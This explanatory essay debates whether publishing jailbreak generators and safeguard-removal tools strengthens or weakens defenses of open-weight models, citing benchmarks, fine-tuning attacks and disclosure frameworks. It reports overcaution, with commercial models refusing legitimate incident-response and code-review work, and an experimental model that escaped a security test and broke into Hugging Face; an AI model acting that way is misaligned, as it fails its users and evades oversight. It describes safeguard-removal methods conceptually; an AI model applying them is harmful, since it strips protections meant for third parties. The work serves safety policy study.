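# Does publishing automated attack tools strengthen or weaken the defenses of open-weight AI models?

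## What attack generators are and whose defenses are in question

An attack generator is software that automatically defeats an AI model's safeguards, which are meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. Academic researchers write attack generators to test how well safeguards hold. Hobbyists write them too, often because they object to models that refuse requests. Much of this software is online for anyone to run, some of it alongside papers reviewed and published by conferences, journals and workshops. People have disagreed since 2023 about whether publishing it is wise.

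The dispute is sharpest over models that the public can download. Once an attack becomes known, a company can change a service it runs on its own servers, but not the copies of a model that others have downloaded. Publication still does not necessarily harm downloadable models, because "the defenses of open-weight models" can mean at least three things, and one tool may strengthen some while weakening others.

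### Open-weight models and closed services

A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from the US broadcaster NPR, compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Alibaba and DeepSeek in China publish such models, and OpenAI has too. The common label "open source" overstates how open these models are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers who publish weights keep back the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, since the weights alone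 are enough to run the model and alter its behavior.

A closed service is a model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that users can reach only through its developer's app or programming interface. Every request passes through systems the developer controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, lists what this control allows the developer to do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and, as a last resort, discontinue the model. None of these measures work on a copy that somebody has downloaded.

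Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, through a company (a host) that runs a copy on its own servers. For these users, an open-weight model looks much like a closed service, and the host can put safeguards around it. According to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (September 2026), seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

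### The layers of safeguard

Developers usually use more than one safeguard, and two of these are built into the model's weights. A developer can leave dangerous material, such as documents on biological weapons, out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The developer can also train the model to refuse harmful requests. According to the NPR report, models trained this way still answer some harmful requests, and users complain that the models refuse innocent ones.

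Three more layers surround the model. Filters are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimum standard for AI security, recommends that filters consider the whole conversation, and treats text filters as too easy to bypass to be used alone. Monitoring means looking for signs of misuse while people use the model. It can include programs that track the model's internal activity as it composes an answer, which the same paper considers harder to fool in many cases than text-only filters. The outermost layer is the account. A provider that detects abuse can ban the customer, and some providers check customers' identities beforehand.

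| Layer | Where it sits | Does it travel with the weights? | What it means to somebody who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data left out of training | In the weights | Yes | The missing knowledge has to come from somewhere else |
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Yes | Removable by changing the weights |
| Input and output filters | Around the model | Only if the developer publishes them too | Optional |
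| Monitoring | On the provider's servers | No | Absent |
| Account bans | On the provider's servers | No | No account to lose |

The two layers that remain with the weights when a model is downloaded differ in tamper resistance, meaning how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to those weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) rates the filtering of training data among the most durable defenses now available. It cites studies in which models that had never seen the hazardous material resisted later tampering far better than models whose developers had added the protection after training. (The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so has a stake in the subject.) However, a user can still supply the missing information along with the question,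 and the model may then use it. Trained refusals are much weaker, and current ones often fail after a small amount of further training.

Filters are an intermediate case, since a developer can publish one together with the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider this valuable but add that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable the filter. Tse and colleagues still see some use in such add-ons because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other companies a basis for their own safety systems.

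### Two attackers

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) conclude that filters and other outside controls cannot constrain an open-weight model, because malicious users can access the model directly. This is true of attackers who have direct access, but not of those who can reach the model only through a service that applies such controls.

Some attackers use a model that somebody else hosts. They can send requests and read answers, which is called black-box access. The host's filters check each message, and the host may keep records and can close the account. The attacker's chances depend on how much protection the host adds, which varies, and whether the model is open-weight or closed makes little difference. In October 2026, Wright reported in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* on a company whose selling point is the absence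 of restrictions.

An attacker who holds the weights has white-box access, which *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), a paper on defending models, describes as covering the model's architecture, weights and internal states. This attacker can avoid every outer layer of defense by not installing it. Only the two inner layers remain, and the attacker can work on those in private for as long as it takes.

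Tse and colleagues observe that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk from frontier models among well-resourced groups. But they also describe how less skilled people can use the work of more skilled ones. They distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources close to those of an AI company. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download and use to do harm.

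Some closed services are a mixed case because they let customers train the company's model further on their own examples. Customers have used this to override safeguards without having the weights, though the company keeps some control. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US government's telecommunications agency, mentions that a provider can inspect the data a customer sends and mix safety examples into the training. The agency found that these measures do not reliably work once the weights are public.

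### Two kinds of attack generator

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so a user can reuse it. A prompt-attack generator is software that produces jailbreaks as text, leaving the model unchanged. Some generators only need to be able to send requests to a model. Others need a model's weights, though not necessarily those of the target. NTIA cites a method, discovered on Meta's open-weight Llama 2, that also worked on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review commissioned by the British government, lists this among the risks of open weights, since the controls on a closed service make its flaws harder to find from outside.

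A safeguard-removal tool alters a model's weights to produce a copy that no longer refuses requests. Users of that copy don't need a jailbreak, and they can share it like any other file. The tool is useless against a closed service because the attacker doesn't have the model's weights. A jailbreak may work on both open-weight models and closed services, but if the model runs on a host's servers, the jailbreak must also get past the host's filters.

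The history of automated attacks on chatbots begins, for most purposes, in July 2023. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described earlier jailbreaks as brittle in practice and requiring considerable human ingenuity. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, described the team's alternative as a simple method with a high success rate. The team's later page, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, calls it the first automated jailbreaking method ever published, but the 2023 paper's abstract is more careful and mentions earlier attempts at automation that had limited success. The later page also credits the paper with a "gold rush" of research into attack and defense, which is the team's assessment of its own influence.

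Methods for removing safeguards developed similarly. According to NTIA, researchers had shown by October 2023 that they could remove the safety training from a mid-sized version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while preserving the model's performance. Doing so still required knowing how to train models. Cheaper methods followed in 2024. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI published a toolkit that combines several removal methods with a set of tests. They built it to let developers measure the "safety gap", the difference between what a model will do with and without its safeguards.

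In 2026, tools for removing a model's safeguards became consumer products. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that work once reserved for a senior specialist at a leading laboratory can now be done on a laptop costing about $400. Schwartz has some interest in raising the alarm because Alice sells safety testing, but his account fits the growth in altered models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026. The developer of one popular removal tool defended it to NPR, saying that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable and that the result is "a stifling intellectual climate".

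### AI models that write exploits

Attack generators are easy to confuse with AI models' ability to write exploits, which made news in 2026. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a flaw in software, while an attack generator targets the safeguards of an AI model. The most capable AI models have learned to write exploits, and the NPR report named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that were getting good at it. Exploit writing is one of the abilities that safeguards are meant to restrict. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of it, while Z.ai temporarily held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk.

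The two overlap when somebody removes the safeguards from a model that can write exploits. The removal tool adds no hacking skill but makes available whatever skill the model already had, so the same tool can be a minor nuisance with a weak model and a serious problem with a strong one. Refusals can also hinder defenders. When an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face first used commercial American models to investigate. Hall reports that they refused to analyze some of the malicious code, and that Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model.

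The debate also borrows two terms from software security. A patch is a change made after release that fixes a known weakness for users. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker about a flaw privately and publishing it after an agreed time for repair. Both depend on the maker still being able to update the product after release.

### Three meanings of "defenses"

Claims that a published tool helps or hurts the defenses of open-weight models may refer to the safeguards of a model that has already been released. These safeguards are the refusals and gaps in knowledge in its weights, and later discoveries don't improve them in the copies people have downloaded.

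They may instead mean the safeguards of unreleased models. The developer of such a model can still choose different training data, try removal tools on it before outsiders do, or postpone the release.

"Defenses" may also mean the protection that hosts and deployers add. A deployer is an organization that builds a model into its own product or service. NTIA gives the example of an online therapy chatbot, whose maker can add filters for harmful mental health content that the developer of a general-purpose model might not have thought of. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model", including the permissions the model gets and the isolation of the computer it runs on. Hosts and deployers can change these protections at any time, but the protections only work against people who use the model through their services. An attacker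 who has the weights can run the model elsewhere.

TamperBench, a public tool from 2026, shows how the three can differ. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, researchers there and at FAR.AI built it to simulate a range of attacks in a standard way, ran it on 21 of the most popular open-weight models, and found that they could tamper with every one. Publishing the tool can't make those 21 models safer and may make them less safe, since the same software may help someone who wants an altered copy. Anyone who knew how could alter the models just as easily before the release, so the degree of harm depends on the release's marginal effect, meaning what it adds to what attackers or defenders could already do.

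A developer working on its next model, however, gains a shared test to run before release, while it can still change the training. A hospital or government agency that relied on a model's refusals now has reason to add its own filters and monitoring, or to buy another model. The university said in its announcement that it hopes procurement will become more rigorous. It did not report that any developer or buyer had changed course, so these two gains, like the harm, are only possibilities.

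## Three answers: release helps, release harms, release changes little

Researchers, companies and hobbyists give three main answers to whether publishing an attack generator helps or harms. Some say publication strengthens defenses, because defenders can do more with a public attack than attackers can. Others say it mainly equips people who could not have worked out the attack themselves. Still others say one more tool changes little for open-weight models, because people with modest means can already remove the models' refusals. Many people agree with parts of more than one answer. FAR.AI, the research organization behind the safety-gap toolkit, has given arguments for both the first and the third.

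### Release helps

Robey (2024) argues explicitly for openness in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Pennsylvania. One chapter presents JailbreakBench, a public benchmark (a shared test for comparing methods) that Robey built with colleagues. It includes a library of working jailbreaks and the models' responses to them. The team wanted results that others could reproduce. At the time, researchers disagreed about what counted as a successful jailbreak, many kept their prompts private, and websites that collected jailbreaks had recently gone offline. Robey acknowledges that the field had hesitated to publish such material because it could be misused.

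In the thesis, Robey defends publication on three grounds. Attackers can already produce jailbreaks, since the code for most attacks is public. The jailbreaks reveal no new information, since language models learn from the web and anything a jailbroken model gives away can be found with a search engine. And developers can train later models to refuse published jailbreaks. Robey concludes that a well-understood threat is safer and easier to defend against than a secret one, but grants that not everyone will share this view of the field. The team sent its jailbreaks to leading AI companies before publishing them. Within two months of JailbreakBench's preliminary release, other researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, were using parts of it.

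The argument about search engines was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because models can now do work that no web page offers ready-made. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Anthropic found in September 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 produced exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. The argument about training holds up better, but it applies only to closed services and models not yet released.

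FAR.AI published a safeguard-removal tool rather than a collection of prompts. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) give four reasons in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*. The toolkit quickly shows how fragile refusals are. It tracks the safety gap across models of different sizes (in their tests, the gap widened with size). It lets different teams measure the same model in the same way. They also hoped that a measurable gap would push developers toward stronger safeguards and inform decisions about release and regulation. As a precedent, they cite AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image-recognition systems from 2020, which they credit with spurring progress in that field. Designers who test a defense only against weak attacks will overrate it, and they are less likely to make that mistake when everyone tests against the same strong attack.

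Outsiders can also use the toolkit to hold developers to account. In the accompanying paper, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence as of mid-2025 that companies had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Meta reported that it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba published a brief safety test of its Qwen-2.5 models, apparently with the refusals in place. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its models. Once the software is public, anyone with suitable hardware can test a model without its safeguards and publish the result, even if the company left such a test out of its report.

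Public attack tools would give governments evidence from someone other than the developer, though governments may not always need such tools to get it. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of two closed Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), it acted after receiving reports of a jailbreak that defeated Fable's restrictions on cyberattack work.

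FAR.AI included dangerous questions in its toolkit to test whether a model complies, but left out the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues thought that a more realistic test, pairing high-risk questions with expert answers, could itself pose a significant security risk. Their argument supports publishing tools for testing safeguards, but doesn't extend to everything those tests might reveal.

### Release harms

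The opposing argument is that releasing a tool lowers the skill needed to carry out an attack. Someone who reads about an attack in a paper still has to understand it, write the code and get it to work. A packaged tool takes care of those steps, so people without that expertise can run the attack. Every copy of an open-weight model is identical, so a method that defeats one copy defeats them all. Nobody can withdraw the tool after release, because even if its author deletes the original, others will already have copies.

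Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) acted on this view in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which measured how well eight open-weight models withstood known jailbreaks. Contributors came from universities and companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA. They published the method, an overall grade for each model and a classification of attacks, but withheld the prompts, the reusable templates and the code. Authorized auditors and trusted researchers can examine the full record under controlled conditions.

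For each item, Maple and colleagues asked whether publishing it would only document a weakness or would materially reduce the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. They considered the risk especially significant when attacks transfer between models, can be used at scale, or work on open-weight models, which nobody can patch centrally. Because the team could not take back anything it published, it treated every decision as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one.

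Maple and colleagues had another reason for secrecy, which conflicts with the case for JailbreakBench. Developers who have the test prompts can train a model to refuse exactly those prompts, and it will then score well without being harder to attack in general. Robey counts training on published jailbreaks as a benefit of openness, while Maple and colleagues think it spoils the test. Both are right for their own purposes, because a set of jailbreaks can be used for either training or testing, but a developer who has trained on it can no longer use it to test how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

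Other critics are more worried about the altered models that safeguard-removal tools produce. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that there is a gap between this and distributing stripped models to everyone. He called the public supply "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, complained that people can now get nearly the best AI capabilities regardless of their intent. (CrowdStrike sells protection against such people.)

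Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism research center NCITE, worries more about altered models encouraging users than about models giving them instructions. In the part of the NPR report carried by WYSU (2026), he describes altered models that cheerfully praise a user's idea of building a bomb, and he fears how this could affect someone with no other social contact.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

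In 2019 OpenAI held back the weights of its larger GPT-2 language models for some months, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that bad actors would build such models anyway, that defenders needed to study them, and that secrecy protected nobody. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2 to show how little the delay achieved. Robey's defense of JailbreakBench uses the same reasoning. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the conditions under which that reasoning holds.

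The framework covers only security and leaves out the benefits of openness for science, the economy and public oversight. A negative verdict under it is therefore a reason against publishing, but not a conclusive one.

Publication gives attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, a situation Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover it independently, learn it from one another, or get it from another research group that was about to publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore the last possibility and ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make.

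Attackers must also find the published research, understand it and be able to apply it. It may contain everything they need, or they may have to add money and knowledge of their own. Knowledge can also transfer between defense and offense. For example, knowing how a detector is designed can help somebody evade it.

The same considerations apply to defenders, who gain little from a warning about something they already know. Three further factors concern defenders alone:

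- **Resources.** Publication helps more if it leads additional people and organizations to work on a solution.
- **An effective solution.** There may be none if the weakness is fundamental to the system, if defenders cannot detect the attack, or if the attack is powerful enough to overwhelm any defense.
- **The cost of spreading the solution.** The operator of a website can fix it for all users at once, whereas other repairs require action from a large number of people, who may not bother.

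The balance matters more, in either direction, when misuse could do more damage. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about AI research in general, before chatbots and the software that attacks them. Their factors apply to the two kinds of attack generator roughly as follows.

| Factor | Prompt-attack generator | Safeguard-removal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery by attackers | Plausible, since people wrote jailbreaks by hand before software did | Hard for most people, though methods have been public since 2023 |
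| Sharing among attackers | Jailbreaks are text and spread easily, but heavy use may alert a host | Altered models spread as ordinary files, so one person's work serves many |
| Receptiveness to the research | A paper reaches specialists; a packaged tool also reaches people who never read papers | The same |
| Sufficiency | Enough against a bare downloaded model; on a hosted model the jailbreak must also pass the filters | Enough for anyone with the weights and a suitable computer, within the limits of the model's abilities |
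| Transfer from attack to defense | Developers can train models and filters on the jailbreaks | Developers can test a new safeguard with the tool but still have to invent the safeguard |
| Defenders' existing knowledge | They know that jailbreaks exist, but a new one may expose an unknown weakness | They have known for years that refusals come off |
| Defenders' capacity and resources | Companies running services have staff and a commercial motive | The work falls to open-weight developers and academic groups |
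| Effective solution | Partial ones: filters, monitoring, account bans, retraining | No reliable one for refusals; leaving data out of training holds up best |
| Detection | A host may notice the attack; on a private machine nobody will | Nobody sees it unless the user publishes the altered model |
| Cost of spreading a solution | Low for a host, which changes one system; downloaded copies stay as they are | Prohibitive for existing copies; only later models benefit |

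A tool that generates prompt attacks on a hosted model comes fairly close to meeting the conditions under which Shevlane and Dafoe favor disclosure. They point out that a vendor of ordinary software can often write a patch within weeks, and that the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches many users automatically. A host's fix for a jailbreak is less complete but can reach users just as fast.

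A tool that removes safeguards from downloaded weights is more like another of their examples. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and owners all over the world would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Open weights are in one respect a harder case, because the lock owners wanted a remedy, while someone who has downloaded a model to misuse it would not install one.

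How much a publication helps attackers also depends on its form. Shevlane and Dafoe list possible outputs, from basic results and insights, through detailed results, code, datasets and trained networks, to easy-to-use tools. Publication makes the greatest difference to people in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A scientific insight mostly helps people who are already very capable. Code makes more difference to less capable people, because experts could reconstruct it from the paper. If applying the knowledge takes hardly any skill, the zone includes almost everybody.

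A packaged safeguard-removal tool belongs at that end of the list. Since people with the least skill can download an altered model, the tool may matter most to those who make and share such models.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that misuse such as imitating a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploits ordinary trust between people, and no software update can fix that. This applies only partly to attack generators, which exploit weaknesses in models that may have technical solutions. The difficulty of getting a solution to every copy still applies, as does the concern about society's slow defenses once somebody uses a model stripped of its safeguards for fraud or disinformation.

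The framework includes options between full publication and silence. Researchers can describe a result without releasing the code, share a tool only with other scientists, or put extra effort into defensive tools and publish those. Shevlane and Dafoe also want researchers to judge a whole line of work instead of a single paper, because others may improve a method that looks too crude to be dangerous.

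### Release changes little

The third answer concerns the model more than the tool. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, another FAR.AI study, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) showed that further training can make a model give detailed answers to arbitrary harmful requests. This worked on open-weight models and on closed models that customers can train through services including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Newer models appeared more vulnerable. They conclude that, until somebody finds safeguards that resist tampering, companies and policymakers should treat the release of any fine-tunable model (one that users can train further) as also the release of its "evil twin", which is as capable as the original and will serve any malicious purpose within its abilities.

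Murphy and colleagues use the evil twin to argue for tamper-resistant safeguards. The abstract of their study contains no conclusion about publishing tools, but one follows easily from the argument. If releasing the weights also releases the twin, the developer's decision to release them creates the danger. A new removal tool is then just another way to get a model that was already available, so withholding the tool protects very little. This reasoning would also help justify FAR.AI's toolkit, which came out about two weeks after the study, because even a modest gain in measurement makes the toolkit worth publishing if it adds little danger.

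*Willing but Unable* (2026) argues that its own publication changes little. The study removes refusals from models that write computer code, so that researchers can generate insecure programs and use them to train software that finds flaws. According to its ethics statement, the removal method was already public and available as software, so anyone able to apply it did not need the paper. But the statement advises anyone who extends the work to other kinds of flaw, particularly memory errors in C and C++ programs, to weigh the risk of misuse again before releasing anything.

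One of the two main objections is that releases should be judged together, across the whole field. Each team can truthfully point to the tools that came before, and its own release gives the next team another tool to point to. The marginal effect of each release may be small even though the releases together have made a great difference. This objection is strongest for new methods and for the first easy version of an old one. When a method has been public for years and many people have the code, restraint now would not undo much.

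The other objection is that someone still has to make the evil twin, and what is easy for specialists like Murphy and colleagues may be out of reach for other people. The law firm Akerman describes a *Financial Times* test in which a journalist used a packaged tool to remove the safeguards of Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without special hardware. People who think tools change little can cite this as proof that refusals were never much of an obstacle, while those who think tools do harm can reply that the tool made the job easy.

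In any case, the argument does not cover a prompt-attack generator aimed at a hosted model, because that attacker cannot alter the weights.

### Users' control over their own models

Some people who remove safeguards do not think they are attacking anything. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the tool developer who complained to NPR of a stifling climate, calls the training that produces refusals "censorship". In the same report from Michigan Public, he said that AI processes and retrieves information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it as they use other tools. He told Stokel-Walker that removing the refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine".

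The underlying claim is that a person who runs a model on their own computer is entitled to choose what it answers. If this is right, publishing attack tools needs no security benefit to justify it. The claim is strongest when only the user bears the consequences, and weaker when the user wants help harming someone else, who had no say in the matter.

Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in is a practical example of the claim. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, refused to help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the logs were full of real attack commands and that the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead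 of days. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

Andrew Ng (2026), a co-founder of the online course company Coursera, describes a similar experience with a routine check in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. He asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to look for weaknesses in OpenWorker, a program that he and a colleague had released. One stopped partway through, and the other offered to continue with a less capable model. His team finished the review with two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng saw no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, pointed to 15 critical security bugs that Kimi K3 had fixed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused.

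Generalizing from the experience, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, who already use AI agents and respect no safeguards. He argued that open models are the fastest way to supply those capabilities to everyone. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. Delangue and Ng both have an interest in the outcome, because Hugging Face's business depends on open models and Ng campaigns for them.

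These cases are good evidence that refusals can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence in favor of safeguard-removal tools. Hugging Face ran the version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai had published, and neither Hugging Face nor Ng describes removing any safeguards first. They needed a capable model that would do the work on hardware they controlled. A closed service could meet part of that need by verifying security teams and letting them do more. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to choose and test a model of their own before an incident. The case for removal tools would be stronger if open-weight models began to refuse the same work.

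Some uses call for a model without refusals. According to WYSU, Noam Schwartz of the AI security company Alice mentions catching criminals and cybersecurity research, and Hunter adds that the police may want to simulate terrorist attacks. A professional team could do this work with a tool available only to vetted users, so these uses don't by themselves require a public download. Weidmann's argument does depend on public release, because he objects to anyone deciding who may have such a tool.

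Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, opposes an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models because they fill a gap that the leading American companies leave. But he expects somebody to strip the safeguards from each capable new model so that people can misuse it. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research underlies a common method for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

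### Where the answers part

The three answers differ on four points, and the first is whether repair is possible. Nobody in this debate thinks a developer can fix a copy on somebody else's computer, but they disagree about what else might count as a repair. Robey's argument depends on later models refusing more reliably and on enough people switching to them. Maple and colleagues consider the remaining copies reason enough for caution. Much depends on how long an old model stays useful to an attacker, and on whether its successors' safeguards are any harder to remove.

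FAR.AI hoped that attacks would lead to better safeguards, and cited a precedent from image recognition. Automated attacks on chatbots have been public since 2023, which is long enough to check whether safeguards have improved as a result. The question needs separate answers for closed services and open-weight models.

The sides can agree that specialists easily strip safeguards from models and still disagree about whether packaged tools matter for everyone else. If most people who use a published tool could have managed without it, its marginal effect on misuse is small, and Murphy and colleagues are right to focus on the release of the weights. But if the tool brings in people who would otherwise have given up, Woodward's distinction between what determined criminals can do and what everybody can get matters. The answer may differ for a paper, research code and a program that people can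 run with hardly any instructions.

Much of the argument for openness rests on computer security, where researchers have published working exploits for decades, some in free toolkits such as Metasploit. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosure often helps there, but they attribute this to the fact that attackers would probably have found the flaws anyway and vendors can usually write and deliver a patch easily. If that explanation is right, the precedent applies well to hosted models but poorly to downloaded weights. Patches don't always protect ordinary software either, though, since many people never install them.

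## Why released weights cannot be patched, and what can be done instead

### One weakness in two settings

Anthropic's response to a flaw in Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly a closed service can be changed when necessary. After the model's release on June 9, 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it past its safeguards, so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Their report led to the American export controls of June 12. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's response. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all users because it could not check nationalities in real time. It then trained a new filter to target the reported behavior, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and restored the service on July 1. Users did not have to install anything.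 If the filter blocks a request, an older model answers it.

This repair was narrower than most software patches because it covers only one technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. Anthropic can correct that later, since the developer of a closed service can loosen or tighten its filters after launch. It has already done this with Fable's biology filter, which was deliberately broad at launch. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it to let more harmless questions through.

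If somebody had reported the same weakness in an open-weight model, the developer could have reproduced it, retrained the model and published a corrected version, perhaps just as fast. The correction would have reached only people who downloaded it and customers of hosts that switched to it. Every earlier copy would have kept working as before. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to its previous version after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

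Attackers can therefore choose among versions, and their best choice is the least protected one that can do the job. How long an old version stays useful depends on the job. A model that can write a convincing scam letter today will still be able to write one in ten years. But a model used for breaking into well-defended software loses value as defenders use newer models to find the same flaws first.

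Copies of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, will remain useful for some time. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking skills similar to those of a closed Anthropic model from February. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put its hacking skills four to seven months behind those of the best closed models. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. As the gap narrows, a downloaded copy is closer to the best available models at release and takes longer to become obsolete.

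After the Fable episode, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The company may raise a jailbreak's final rating if it has no quick way to fix the problem, which would nearly always be the case for copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Publication alone can also raise the rating, because one of the scale's four scores is for how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero.

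### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when the lack of a patch matters most. All the numbers in it are invented. Attackers make 1,000 attempts a day to get harmful help from a model, and somebody publishes a new attack generator. The successes that the tool adds are the number of attempts per day, times the rise in the success rate, times the number of days the tool keeps working:

added successes = attempts per day × (new rate − old rate) × days

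On a closed service, existing tools succeed 2% of the time and the new one succeeds 40% of the time until the developer deploys a fix on day 14. At 1,000 attempts a day, the new tool adds 1,000 × 0.38 × 14 = 5,320 successes. On an open-weight model with weak safeguards, existing tools already succeed 38% of the time, and the new one succeeds 40% of the time. Nobody can fix the copies, so the new tool works for the full year and adds 1,000 × 0.02 × 365 = 7,300 successes.

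These totals are fairly close, even though the tool works 26 times as long on the open-weight model. The tool adds little each day there because that model's safeguards were already failing. The result changes if the open-weight model starts with safeguards as good as the closed service's.

| Setting | Success rate before | Success rate after | Days the tool works | Successes it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
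| Closed service | 2% | 40% | 14 | 5,320 |
| Open-weight model, weak safeguards | 38% | 40% | 365 | 7,300 |
| Open-weight model, strong safeguards | 2% | 40% | 365 | 138,700 |

Without the new tool, attackers would have succeeded 138,700 times in a year against the weak open-weight model and 7,300 times against the strong one. With it, they succeed 146,000 times against either model. Publishing the tool therefore removes all the added protection of the stronger safeguards.

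Publishing an attack does more harm as open-weight safeguards improve. Another removal tool may make little difference to models whose refusals are already easy to remove, but it would matter for a model whose safeguards had held until then. Researchers who break a promising new defense therefore have more reason to hesitate before releasing working code than those who break a weak one again, although their result is also more interesting to publish.

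The example assumes that nobody else would have published the same attack. If another group had released it 90 days later anyway, the first release would be responsible for 34,200 of the 138,700 added successes against the strong model. The example also assumes that the fix on the closed service works completely, that attackers keep using the same open-weight model all year, and that the new tool does not attract more attackers. It counts every answer the safeguards should have blocked as one success, though some answers are far more dangerous than others. It also leaves out what developers learn from the tool and build into later models, which is the main benefit that supporters of publication expect.

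Advance notice to the developer also does more to protect a closed service than an open-weight model. If the researchers had told the closed service about the attack 14 days before publishing, the fix would have been ready when the tool came out, and the tool would have led to no additional successful attacks. The same notice to the open-weight model's developer would not have protected the copies already downloaded.

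### What remains possible after release

Developers and hosts still have some ways to limit misuse of a model that is already public. Most of these affect attackers who use a copy on someone else's servers, while attackers who hold the weights are much harder to restrict.

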